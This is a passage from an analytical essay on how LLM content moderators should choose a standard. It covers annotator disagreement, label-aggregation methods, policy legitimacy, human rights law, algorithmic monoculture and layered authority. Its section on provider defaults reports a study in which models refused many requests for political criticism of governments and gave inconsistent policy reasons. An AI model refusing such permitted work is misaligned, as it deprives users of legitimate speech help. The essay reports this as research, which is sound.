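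Comparing groups of annotators needs more caution, because groups can disagree over a post due to knowledge rather than values. People who know a slang term, for example, will read a post differently from people who don't. Values also vary within groups. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, argues that a simple split between insiders and outsiders misses the range of views inside each community.

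Annotators' explanations can also help show why they disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Some pairs of annotators highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. They had evidently read the post, so it is more likely that they drew the line in different places than that they were careless. But each post had only three annotators and the dataset doesn't describe them, so nobody can tell whether the difference came from their backgrounds or was purely individual.

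Sometimes annotators disagree because they lack the facts. Harvey and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and it clearly is one for the harassment-only site, because no rewording of its rule would tell an annotator what a user posted last week. Chen (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested a method that matches the remedy to the cause by measuring ambiguity and disagreement separately in a first round of ratings, then either adding context or having the raters deliberate. For the most uncertain tenth of a set of online comments, ambiguity fell by 25.7 percent but disagreement by only 11.2 percent. When raters judged how similar two words are, disagreement fell by 22.2 percent. Perhaps people's views on toxicity rest more on values, which discussion is less likely to change.

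Harvey and colleagues describe annotation managers who responded to low agreement by rejecting the work of many annotators and refusing to pay for it. If unclear instructions caused the disagreement, this is unfair to those annotators, and the next batch will have the same trouble.

### Recording opinions or applying a rule

Whether disagreement is a fault depends on the annotators' task. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, annotators record their own views, as in a survey, so disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive labelling, they put their own views aside and apply a rule that someone else wrote, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap.

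They illustrated the difference by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and having every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third, a control group, answered the same question about criteria with only a short definition. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters.

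| What annotators had to apply | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Their own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Members of the control group were supposed to apply a definition, yet they agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own opinions did, and the posts that divided the two groups did not differ systematically. When a rule is short, annotators apparently fill in the rest from their own views. The civility site's rule is only "Be civil; do not insult other people", so labels collected under it would probably be descriptive even if they were called prescriptive.

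A platform that wants a model to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels, while descriptive labels are more useful for learning what different users would accept. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets mix the two by accident, so they neither capture people's beliefs properly nor apply one belief consistently.

### How a model absorbs a policy nobody wrote

Suppose the civility site asks visitors whether each of 50,000 comments is rude, then trains a classifier on their answers. As with Perspective, the labels become an unwritten policy that users can't read and the site can't amend clause by clause. Whether the classifier flags a particular joke about appearance depends on who answered, what they were asked and how the site combined their answers.

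In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) examined who had labeled a public dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. On average, 74 percent of the annotators behind a label were White. Training a classifier on the majority labels would therefore give White people about three quarters of the votes, even though nobody had decided they should have that share.

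The wording of the question also affects how people label content, even when it seems neutral. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people give different labels when asked a factual question than when asked whether the same facts break a rule. For example, a site might ask annotators whether a comment mentions someone's appearance and treat every "yes" as a violation. Annotators asked whether the comment broke the rule might excuse some of those comments. In the same study, models trained on factual labels gave significantly different judgments from models trained on judgments about the rule, and this difference could affect performance more than the size of the dataset.

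Combining the answers can even make the unwritten policy contradict itself. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) that different annotators usually label different posts. If the majority on one panel finds a phrase offensive and the majority on another does not, the dataset will contain the same phrase under both labels, even though every annotator was consistent.

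Prescriptive labels also reflect somebody's views, but those views are written in the guidelines, where people can challenge them. Recording which guideline was used for each label also helps, but annotators seldom do this, and *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) identifies only one earlier method that required it.

General LLMs have the same problem, because their developers train them on safety labels from people and other models. These labels are one source of a model's default, and defaults can differ quite a lot between models. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label chatbot replies about drugs and weapons, and every pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the replies.

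### What 104 raters made of the same conversations

Annotation projects typically use three to five people per item, which is too few to show who disagrees with whom. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming to balance age, racial and ethnic groups. They all rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They answered 16 questions covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a "yes" to any question counted as a rating of unsafe.

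The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 produced 36,400 ratings, of which just over 60 percent were safe, 33 percent unsafe and 6 percent unsure. Trust and safety experts also labelled every conversation, and the crowd's majority differed from their label in 34 percent of cases. The experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe in 30 percent of conversations, while the reverse happened in 4 percent. A company that trained on the crowd's majority would therefore get a much more permissive model than one that trained on the experts' labels.

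Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. Anyone who claims that one group is more consistent than another should therefore specify the measure of agreement.

Oesterling and colleagues later searched the DICES ratings for patterns that held for one group of raters but not another. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, whereas older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters objected to a reply about tea for a cough, which one could read as medical advice, but raters with less education did not.

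These patterns could reflect differences in values or an unclear rule, since Oesterling and colleagues say the instructions didn't specify whether changing the subject was a safe response. They also describe the data using all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped, so some of the patterns may be noise.

### Seventy annotators and thirty

Suppose 100 annotators judge a comment on the civility site. Seventy belong to one group and 30 to another, perhaps the group that the comment mocks. Twenty percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second call it abusive. That is 14 people plus 27, or 41 percent of the annotators, so the comment stays up under a majority vote. Weighting the two groups equally raises the share to 55 percent, the average of 20 and 90, and the comment is removed.

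The two calculations differ only in the weight given to the second group. The annotators' judgments and the site's rule are the same in both. If that weight is w, the share calling the comment abusive is 20 + 70w percent, which passes 50 percent once w exceeds three sevenths, or about 43 percent. Choosing how many of the second group sit on the panel is therefore a policy choice, because it determines what happens to the comment.

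Neither weighting is neutral. The 70/30 split may match the site's users, or it may only reflect who signs up for annotation work. Equal weights protect the smaller group but give each of its members more than twice the say of a member of the larger group. The site could also leave the weights alone and remove anything that at least 40 percent of annotators call abusive, a threshold the comment meets even with the original panel.

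A smaller panel's verdict depends more on who happens to be on it. If the site picks three of the 100 annotators at random, a majority of the three will call the comment abusive about 37 percent of the time.

### Four ways to handle the votes

Majority voting turns the 100 answers into a single label, "not abusive", before training begins. This is sensible when people disagree because of random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. But when they disagree because of their values, majority voting removes the smaller group's objections from the data. In the DICES dataset, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had identifiable objections to conversations that the overall majority had rated safe.

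Modelling each annotator separately keeps their answers apart until the final prediction. In the method of Davani and colleagues, a language model turns a post into a list of 768 numbers, and a separate output layer for each annotator learns to predict that person's label from those numbers. Each layer learns only from the posts its annotator labelled, while the language model learns from everyone's labels. For a new post, every layer predicts a label, and the most common one becomes the final prediction.

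Davani and colleagues tested this on hate speech, with 18 annotators, and on six emotions, with 82. Across these seven tasks, the method did as well as or better than training on majority labels. The spread of its predictions also matched real disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty. But if the method predicted all 100 annotators perfectly in the 70/30 case, 41 layers would predict "abusive" and the comment would stay. A site could use these predictions to weigh the groups differently, but someone would still have to choose the weights. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports better results from grouping annotators by how they agree and modelling each group, which also takes less computing power than a model for every annotator.

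Jury learning requires the operator to choose how much weight each group of annotators gets. Gordon and colleagues' model predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, using the text, the annotator's groups and what it has learned about that annotator. The operator specifies a jury, such as twelve seats split evenly between two groups. The software then draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of the averages.

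It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. With simple yes-or-no votes in the 70/30 case, giving the second group five of the twelve seats produces an expected 49 percent of votes for removal, so the comment stays. A sixth seat raises that to 55 percent, which is enough to remove it.

On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the model missed individual annotators' ratings by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a conventional classifier. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. The model's errors are still large when the cut-off for "toxic" is 1. Averaging reduces the error, which was 0.27 for panels of ten.

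Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The 16 whose designs they could analyse gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their share in the original dataset. On average, these juries reversed 13.6 percent of the conventional classifier's decisions, and the reversals tended to be on comments that annotators had already disagreed about.

However, a simulated jury predicts opinions. It could estimate how toxic its members would find the haircut comment, but it can't be expected to apply the roasting forum's rule about consent, because the original annotators never saw that rule. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could use juries to avoid taking a position on policy and to escape blame for its decisions.

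The remaining approach is to predict the distribution of labels, here 41 percent abusive and 59 percent not. Researchers compare systems that do this in a recurring competition, Learning with Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The 2023 edition covered hate speech and offensive language, but the 2025 edition covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one statement follows from another, so it is only indirect evidence about moderation.

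For irony, the score was the sum of the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. Predicting an even split for the 41/59 comment would score 0.18, and a perfect prediction would score 0. The best team scored 0.422, equivalent to missing the share by about 21 percentage points. A baseline that always predicted the most common distribution scored 0.518. Some of this error is unavoidable because a typical item had about five annotators, so one person could move the share by 20 points.

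Teams also had to predict individual annotators' labels. For irony, the best system was wrong 28.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.6 percent for always guessing the most frequent label, and no other team did significantly better than that guess. Results were much better on two small datasets in which the same four people labelled everything and explained their answers. The winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier labels improved predictions a lot, while demographic details made almost no difference. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results are little evidence of how well these systems would predict the views of new annotators.

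Even with a perfect distribution of annotators' judgments, the civility site would still have to choose a threshold, and the 41 percent alone wouldn't show that most of the objections came from one group.

### Would a precise enough policy end the disagreement?

There is good evidence that vague rules cause some of the disagreement among annotators, and a site might argue that they cause all of it, so it needs none of these methods. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators with detailed guidelines agreed far more than those with a short definition. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, used a panel of models to judge compliance with written rules in 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. Revising ambiguous rules and telling the models how to interpret a rule each made the judgments significantly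 more consistent. Discussion can also help. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators who disagreed on 31 randomly chosen posts settled 21 by discussing them, refining their guidelines as they went, and a third annotator decided the other ten.

But a rule can be precise only about cases its drafters thought of. Suppose the civility site adds, "A negative remark about a person's appearance is an insult, even as a joke." That settles the haircut comment, but if somebody then writes "Brave haircut", annotators have to decide whether the remark is negative. Röttger and colleagues accept that drafters can only approximate complete guidelines, and note that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines by 2021. Adding pages may not help much, since the participants in Quint and colleagues' study were especially inconsistent about platforms with long guidelines.

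Language models also read the same text differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's published specification for its own models. The three reached only moderate agreement, and the researchers found that the models interpreted the specification's principles and wording in fundamentally different ways. He et al. observe that courts have the same difficulty even with carefully drafted laws, and manage it with precedents and accepted methods of interpretation.

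A more precise rule may lead annotators to agree on labels, but it doesn't remove their difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying an ambiguous policy often requires a choice between values. In the 70/30 case, both groups could learn to apply "even as a joke" and remove the haircut comment, though many of the 70 might still have preferred an exemption for jokes. By writing the rule this way, the site has overruled them. That may be the right decision, and the explicit wording at least lets them see it.

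Annotators can also easily agree on how to apply a bad rule. Nearly everyone could apply a ban on the word "barber" the same way, but the ban would do very little for civility.

The objection therefore holds for many posts but not all. Some posts, such as "Brave haircut", are underdetermined cases, on which careful readers of the same policy can reach different verdicts. Annotators may also disagree because they were careless or lacked context, so low agreement alone isn't enough to identify an underdetermined case. To check, the site could give several trained readers the full context, ask each to name the part of the policy they relied on, and let them discuss it. If they still disagree and each can defend a verdict from the text, the policy doesn't settle the case. The site can then amend the policy, record a decision as a precedent, or leave the post to a human moderator. Until then,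 a test that accepts only one verdict will penalise a moderator for a reasonable reading.

An LLM moderator has to recognise such posts before it can refer them to a person, and its own confidence may be a poor guide. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be confident about posts that divide people, and so fail to send satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language to human reviewers. Wawer (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, looked for a better signal in the reasoning of several LLM agents. On 1,000 items from a hate speech dataset, the pattern of the agents' reasoning and verdicts predicted human disagreement better than how much the agents disagreed. The most promising sign of a conflict over values was agents reasoning alike but reaching different conclusions. Both results depend on who labelled the test data, and regulars on the roasting forum would probably disagree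 about different posts.

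## Which standard has the best claim to be followed

The civility site will overrule somebody however it words its rule on jokes. It needs a claim to make that choice, one strong enough that a model built by another company should apply the site's answer instead of its own.

### Four tests for a policy

A policy is legitimate if it is lawful, if its author was entitled to make it, and if the people it binds can know it and challenge it. A policy can meet all these conditions and still be fussy or mistaken, as many laws are.

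| Test | How to check it | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Look for a law that forbids the rule or its enforcement | Which country's law counts, and whether a repressive law deserves obedience |
| Made by someone entitled to make it | Ask who wrote it and what gives them authority over the site | Whether ownership is enough when millions of people depend on the site |
| Known to those it binds | See whether a user could have read it before posting | Whether publication is enough if hardly anyone reads the rules |
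| Open to challenge | Try to contest a verdict, and then the rule itself | Whether a company may judge complaints against itself |

The civility site's rule has a fairly strong claim to be followed. No law obliges the site to carry jokes about strangers, its owner wrote the rule, and the rule appears above the comment box. Its main weakness is that the owner also hears the appeals. Meta has gone further than most companies on appeals. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that the Board checks Meta's decisions on posts against the company's policies, values and human rights commitments, and that Meta must carry out the results.

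Entitlement is the most disputed of the four. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares a platform writing its content policy to a newspaper's editorial board or a bookseller choosing stock. On that view, owning a platform is enough to entitle a company to set its policy. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, objects that platforms limit people's basic freedoms without constitutional authorisation or democratic approval, so they have to earn acceptance by how they govern. The two views differ a great deal over Facebook, though hardly at all over a small comment section.

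### Legitimacy before accuracy

Huang argues against judging LLM moderators mainly by accuracy. Accuracy is usually measured against the verdicts of human moderators, who often disagree, as judges do. Of the 43 free speech cases Huang counts at the US Supreme Court in the 20 years to June 2024, 26 drew a dissent and seven were decided five to four. High overall accuracy can also hide who suffers from the mistakes, since a system that is right 99.99 percent of the time could still make most of its errors against one minority.

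Huang therefore separates easy cases from hard ones. Easy cases have a clear answer, and users want it to be correct, fast and transparent. In hard cases people may never agree on the answer, so acceptance depends on the quality of the reasons and on whether users had a say. Any one of four conditions can make a case hard:

- The context is unclear. "William is such a Cheesehead" sounds affectionate to an American who thinks of Green Bay Packers fans, but a Dutch reader may recognise a slur from the Second World War.
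- The rule is vague. Facebook removed a post that wrongly attributed a quotation to Joseph Goebbels, under a ban on supporting or praising dangerous people. The Oversight Board found that the rule gave no examples of "support" or "praise".
- Several rules apply. Facebook took down the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam because of its rule on child nudity, then restored it for its historical importance.
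- The wording of a rule works against its purpose. Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot", since "cowardly" was a negative claim about character. The Board agreed that the comment broke the rule but overturned the removal, citing Facebook's values and human rights law.

Whether a case is easy or hard depends on the policy. The haircut comment is easy to judge under a rule against sustained harassment, but hard under a civility rule that doesn't mention jokes. Huang also fears that a single measure of accuracy would impose one set of values on everybody. That is a good argument against one standard for all platforms, but a much weaker one against measuring each moderator by its own site's policy. So the policy has to be chosen before a moderator's accuracy can be meaningfully measured.

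Huang would use LLMs to pick out hard cases, explain decisions, inform human reviewers and help users contest verdicts, but not to replace experts on hard cases or cheaper classifiers on easy ones. The advice on hard cases doesn't depend on speed, but the advice on easy cases rests partly on how expensive and slow models were in 2024. Meta's plans suggest that both problems have shrunk.

### The law and human rights

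The law comes from a more respectable source than any other candidate. Legislatures make it in public, courts interpret it, and it binds every platform in the country equally. David Kaye, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued in a 2018 report that public institutions should generally decide complex questions of fact and law, because companies have mainly economic motives and may not give people due process.

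But very few moderation decisions depend on the law. Platforms justify almost all their restrictions in the EU by citing their own terms, and a site that enforced only the law would in most places have to allow the haircut joke, along with off-topic posts and much abuse. Some laws are also bad. Kaye's report mentions laws that make it a crime to publish content said to be blasphemous, false or critical of the state, and laws against "extremism" that don't define the word.

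Kaye instead proposed that companies write the principles of international human rights law directly into their terms of service. Lawfare noted that this would be a significant change, since most companies don't base their standards on any single body of law. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Kaye wanted them to give up a discretionary approach built on "generic and self-serving 'community' needs". The human rights principles come from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under Article 19, a state that restricts speech must show that the restriction is set out in a clear law, serves a legitimate aim, and goes no further than necessary.

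Susan Benesch makes the best case for human rights standards in *But Facebook's Not a Country*, arguing that no other source of rules for speech is as widely known or as formally adopted. These standards might also help a company stand up to governments. WITNESS's *New United Nations Report Calls on Companies to Take a Human Rights* (2018) highlights Kaye's argument that states will find it harder to exploit a company's terms for censorship if those terms follow human rights law.

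The legal scholar evelyn douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, shares many of these aims but doubts that the standards can achieve them. The UN's guiding principles for business are not binding, and in many, perhaps most, difficult cases human rights law doesn't determine what a platform should do. Companies may have adopted its language so readily because it constrains them so little. Dvoskin (2023), in *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, adds that the project moves power to experts while appearing to give it to the people.

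Tech Policy Press' *The Limits of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation* answers that human rights law develops through interpretation. For example, the threshold for inhuman and degrading treatment fell over time. This is a fair answer for courts, which publish their interpretations and build on them, but it helps an LLM moderator less. A model given Article 19 and the haircut comment would have to decide immediately what "necessary" means, and would presumably fall back on its default.

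Applied literally, the standards would also forbid too much moderation. A government fine for rude remarks about haircuts would probably fail the necessity test, but a website that deletes the same remarks leaves their author free to make them elsewhere, and douek accepts that platforms have a legitimate interest in curating their services. Human rights law therefore works better as a check on policies than as a replacement for them, and the Oversight Board used it that way in the "cowardly bot" case.

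The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (1 October 2026) announces research that will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system and lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board hopes for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and better moderation in languages that companies have neglected. It also lists bias, invented facts and unreliability during crises as risks. It asked the public when a model should pass a case to a human and how to audit such systems.

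### Consensus and the provider's default

A moderator could instead follow what most platforms do or what most people want. This would free users from one company's whims and make moderation more predictable. But two of the three invented sites allow the haircut comment, so a moderator that followed the majority would have to allow it on the civility site too, and people who came for civility would lose it because other people prefer something else.

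A consensus has no written text and no appeals process. It may not reflect public opinion either. The Cato Institute argues that groups who want more removals lobby platforms hard because they gain a lot from each new rule, while the loss of speech is spread thinly over everyone else. Cato takes a side in this debate, but the mechanism is plausible. Public opinion is a particularly poor guide to moderating dissent. In Hendrix's interview *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation* (2025), the human rights lawyer Marlena Wisniak points out that protest is by definition a minority going against powerful interests or the status quo.

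A site with no staff to write a policy can use the model provider's default for free, and the provider may have tested for dangers that the site never considered. However, the provider didn't write the default for any particular site, and users of the civility site can't read it. Wisniak notes that they also wouldn't know whom to appeal to, since the platform can't explain the model and the provider didn't make the decision.

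Defaults can also contain political patterns that nobody announced. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI by requesting flyers and poems that criticised governments and leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 percent of those about permissive countries, although the requests came from Australia and the models ran mostly on American servers. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

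The researchers used a small number of prompts and couldn't establish why refusal rates differed. When they asked for opinions rather than flyers or poems, the rates did not differ significantly. Writing a flyer is a different task from judging one, so the results don't show that these models would delete criticism of the same governments. But a platform that relies on a model's defaults ought to know that the model might delete such criticism.

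### One model behind many platforms

A default matters more when many platforms share it. Wisniak observes that only a handful of companies build the large models, which other platforms license or adapt. If the company behind a model treats some kind of political content as terrorist material, every platform using the model inherits that judgment unless the platform changes it. Researchers call such dependence on one system an algorithmic monoculture.

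Suppose ten sites each wrongly remove 10 percent of harmless political posts. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten remove a given post is one in ten billion, and its author can almost certainly publish it somewhere. If they share a model and make identical mistakes, the chance is one in ten. Each site's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing the sites one at a time would not reveal the difference. Real mistakes would fall between these extremes.

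A shared default can also erase differences that the sites intended. If the roasting forum, the civility site and the harassment-only site all use a model that treats every joke about a stranger's looks as abuse, the haircut comment is removed from all three, even though their published rules still set three different policies.

Wisniak says that, to her knowledge, this is new. Perspective looks like an earlier case, and a stricter one, because its partners could adjust only a threshold. Platforms that share a policy-conditioned model can each give it different rules. The monoculture argument therefore counts against relying on a shared default, and against sharing a model only to the extent that the model fails to follow the policy it is given.

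### The argument for the platform's published policy

The case for following the deploying platform's policy has four premises:

1. Platforms may lawfully adopt different rules.
2. Users can rely only on rules that someone has told them.
3. The moderator acts on the platform's behalf.
4. Outsiders can check a moderator only against a stated rule.

If all four hold, an LLM moderator should apply the published policy of the platform that deploys it, unless something with greater authority overrides that policy.

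**Platforms may lawfully adopt different rules.** The leading American decision is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited moderation by large platforms, and the Texas law barred them from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back without a final ruling on either law because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they use their standards to decide what their main feeds display, that the First Amendment protects those choices, and that a state may not override them merely to get a better balance of opinion.

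EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* argues that a majority agreed on only one activity as unquestionably expressive, removing or demoting content that breaks a platform's own guidelines. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked what happens if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a large language model works out what that means. In that case, perhaps no person has chosen which views to exclude. Barrett left the question open, but her question suggests that a platform has a better legal claim when its model applies a detailed policy written by people than when the model supplies the standard.

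The obvious objection is market power. A user who dislikes the civility site can go elsewhere, whereas someone banned from Facebook may lose contact with most of the people they wanted to reach. Huang quotes the claim that the largest platforms have more power over free expression than "any court, king, or president ever has". The Supreme Court did not think that owners lose their rights by owning an enviable vehicle for speech, but it distinguished an older case in which the government had limited cable companies' control over access to viewers to keep local broadcasters alive. Governments can therefore act against market power as such. Market power is also a reason to demand better appeals processes from the largest platforms, but it is a poor reason for a model to replace Facebook's rules with its provider's, since that would give the power to another large company whose rules are harder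 to see.

Users can rely only on published rules. A person who posts the haircut joke on the roasting forum has read, or could have read, that jokes are welcome if the target asked for them. Removing the joke under an unpublished standard would punish that person for following the forum's rules.

Hardly anyone reads the rules. Cato's paper puts Facebook's at 292 words in 2005 and 18,662 in a recent public version, which would take more than an hour to read. But a published rule is useful even to people who ignored it when they signed up, because they can look it up after a removal and quote it in an appeal. Journalists and researchers can also read it on everyone's behalf. The criminal code is useful in the same way, though most people haven't read it. This argument doesn't apply to secret rules. According to Cato, public policies often need more detailed, confidential ones to guide how they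 are applied. If a platform gives its model a confidential rule that changes the verdict, the user could not have relied on the real policy, and the premise counts against the platform.

The moderator acts on the platform's behalf. The platform chooses the model, writes its instructions and is responsible for its decisions. It would expect a human moderator who finds haircut jokes harmless to enforce the civility rule against them anyway, and it can expect the same of an LLM.

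That kind of obedience looks less attractive when politics shapes the policy. Kaye's report describes government-allied parties in South-East Asia that reportedly used complaints under platforms' terms of service to restrict political criticism. Meta's January 2025 rewrite raised a related worry. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'*, the Oversight Board said Meta had announced the changes "hastily", outside its regular procedure, and had published nothing about any prior human rights review. Without published reasons, outsiders can't rule out political pressure, though haste doesn't prove it.

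A moderator that resisted such changes would have to decide which ones were illegitimate. Cato worries about governments and activists who push for more removals, while others worry about pressure to permit more abuse. A model that screened out only one kind of pressure would be taking a side. It would also hold users to rules that no longer appear on the site. It is safer for the model to apply the current text and for people to argue about that text in public. The Board could criticise Meta's rewrite because the changes were dated and written down.

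**Outsiders can check a moderator only against a stated rule.** If the civility site publishes its rule, a researcher can check whether the moderator's verdicts on 1,000 comments follow it. If the standard exists only in the model, the researcher can describe the model's verdicts but can't call any of them mistakes.

Vague rules weaken this premise more than market power or political pressure weakens the others. Kaye called both Twitter's ban on "behavior that incites fear about a protected group" and Facebook's distinction between direct attacks and merely distasteful content a subjective and unstable basis for moderation. Checking a verdict against a rule achieves little if nearly any verdict would fit. But even vague rules exclude some verdicts. A moderator that removed "Nice haircut" under the civility rule would be wrong, because no reasonable reading of the rule prohibits it. The premise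 supports deferring to the policy where its text decides the case. Where the text doesn't, the case is underdetermined, and a model that settles it alone is applying its own default, whatever the platform claims.

The four premises make a good case for preferring the platform's policy to the provider's default. A platform's policy can still leave some decisions to communities and users, so the premises don't show that the platform must decide everything centrally.

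### What communities and users can decide

A community's rules come from people who know the community. For *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 rules from 5,225 communities that account for about two thirds of activity on Reddit. Almost 90 percent of the communities had rules about the content of posts, but only 21 percent had rules about who could take part. Members spoke more positively about how their community was run where rules covered participation, formatting or commercial activity, and where rules told people what to do instead of what not to do.

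Adding a rule immediately improved members' views, but the improvement usually faded after about six months. The researchers adjusted for differences between communities, including size and topic, but communities chose their own rules, so some other difference could still explain part of the pattern. Members' satisfaction also doesn't prove that a rule is fair, because people the moderators drove out are no longer there to complain. A community's rules have a stronger claim to be followed when the platform sets limits on them and hears appeals.

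The rules also need to be written down. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested whether 17 models could infer the preferences of Reddit communities from a description. Choosing from about four replies, the best model picked the community's favourite 40 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for random guessing. Models did worse on small communities. The models tested included GPT-4o and Grok 4, and newer ones may well do better. But the right answers came from Reddit votes, and a popular comment can still break the rules, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict what a community likes. Members would still need a written policy that they could read and contest.

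Users have the strongest claim to decide what they themselves see. Wisniak gives the example of one person who welcomes gory content and another who wants nothing remotely sensitive, and suggests that an LLM could moderate differently for each. Personal settings protect only the person who chooses them. If the stranger in the photograph hides jokes about appearance, everyone else can still read the haircut comment and laugh. Settings therefore work well for posts that bother the viewer but badly for harassment or threats.

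### Which kind of pluralism fits a moderator

A moderator that serves different platforms, communities and users has to be pluralistic in some sense. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when someone asks it to.

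On the haircut comment, an Overton-pluralistic moderator would explain that some people consider it an insult and others a harmless joke. That could help a human reviewer with a hard case or a committee revising the rule, but it doesn't decide whether the comment is abusive. A distributional moderator modelled on the 100 annotators who split 41 to 59 would call the comment abusive 41 percent of the time, so two users who posted the same joke could get opposite decisions by chance. Sorensen and colleagues themselves say such randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

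Steerable pluralism suits content moderation. It requires a model M, given a query x and an attribute a, to produce a response M(x, a) that is consistent with a. For a moderator, x is the post and a is the policy P, so M(x, P) should equal V(P, x), the correct verdict under P. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) also links steerable pluralism to organisations in general, which want a model to adopt their own policies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts adapting a model to a single user as steerable too, so a moderator could use the same ability to apply a user's own settings.

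"Faithfully" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. In one of the domains that *Whose Alignment?* studied, models reached similar output accuracy even though their decision processes differed greatly in how well they matched an organisation's policy. A moderator might remove the haircut comment because the civility rule forbids it, or because its default is to disapprove of mockery. The verdict is the same either way, but if the site changes the rule to allow such comments, a moderator acting on its default would still remove them.

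Steering also needs limits, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that any choice of which perspectives to permit may be subjective or arbitrary. They also warn that broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes. A site that tells its model to "judge like a young gamer" risks this, which is another reason to supply a written policy.

### An order of authority

The law, the platform, the community and the user can each set the standard for different decisions, in that order of authority.

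| Layer | What it decides | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Law | What the platform must remove or carry in a given country | Bind people outside its jurisdiction |
| Platform | What the service carries, and which choices it leaves to communities | Permit what the law forbids |
| Community | Extra rules for its own space | Grant exceptions that the platform has not allowed |
| User | What that user sees | Remove a post for everyone else |

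A post reaches a user only if all four layers permit it. Some large services already work roughly like this. Cato describes platforms that have a core policy for everyone and additional rules for particular communities, as well as decentralised services, such as Mastodon and Bluesky, that can give users still more control.

Under the formula, the roasting forum could not exist on a general platform with a flat ban on insults, because every joke would fall outside P. To allow the forum, the platform would have to write an exception into its own policy, for instance by permitting insults in communities where the target has asked for them. A platform that uses layers should therefore mark which rules are fixed and which ones communities may relax. Otherwise an LLM moderator that receives both the platform's policy and the forum's rules has to guess whether a forum rule is an authorised exception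 or a violation.

People can use human rights standards to criticise the law and the platform's policy, but these standards rarely settle how to moderate a single post, so they don't form a separate layer. The provider doesn't have its own layer either, though it has some control over its own product, which can bring it into conflict with the platform.

### When the provider forbids the rule

Suppose a site for members of one religious denomination removes posts by outsiders, which is lawful where the site operates. The site wants an LLM to enforce this rule, but the provider's terms forbid using the model to sort people by religion. Providers generally build their models to put the provider's instructions first, so the site can't simply order the model to enforce it.

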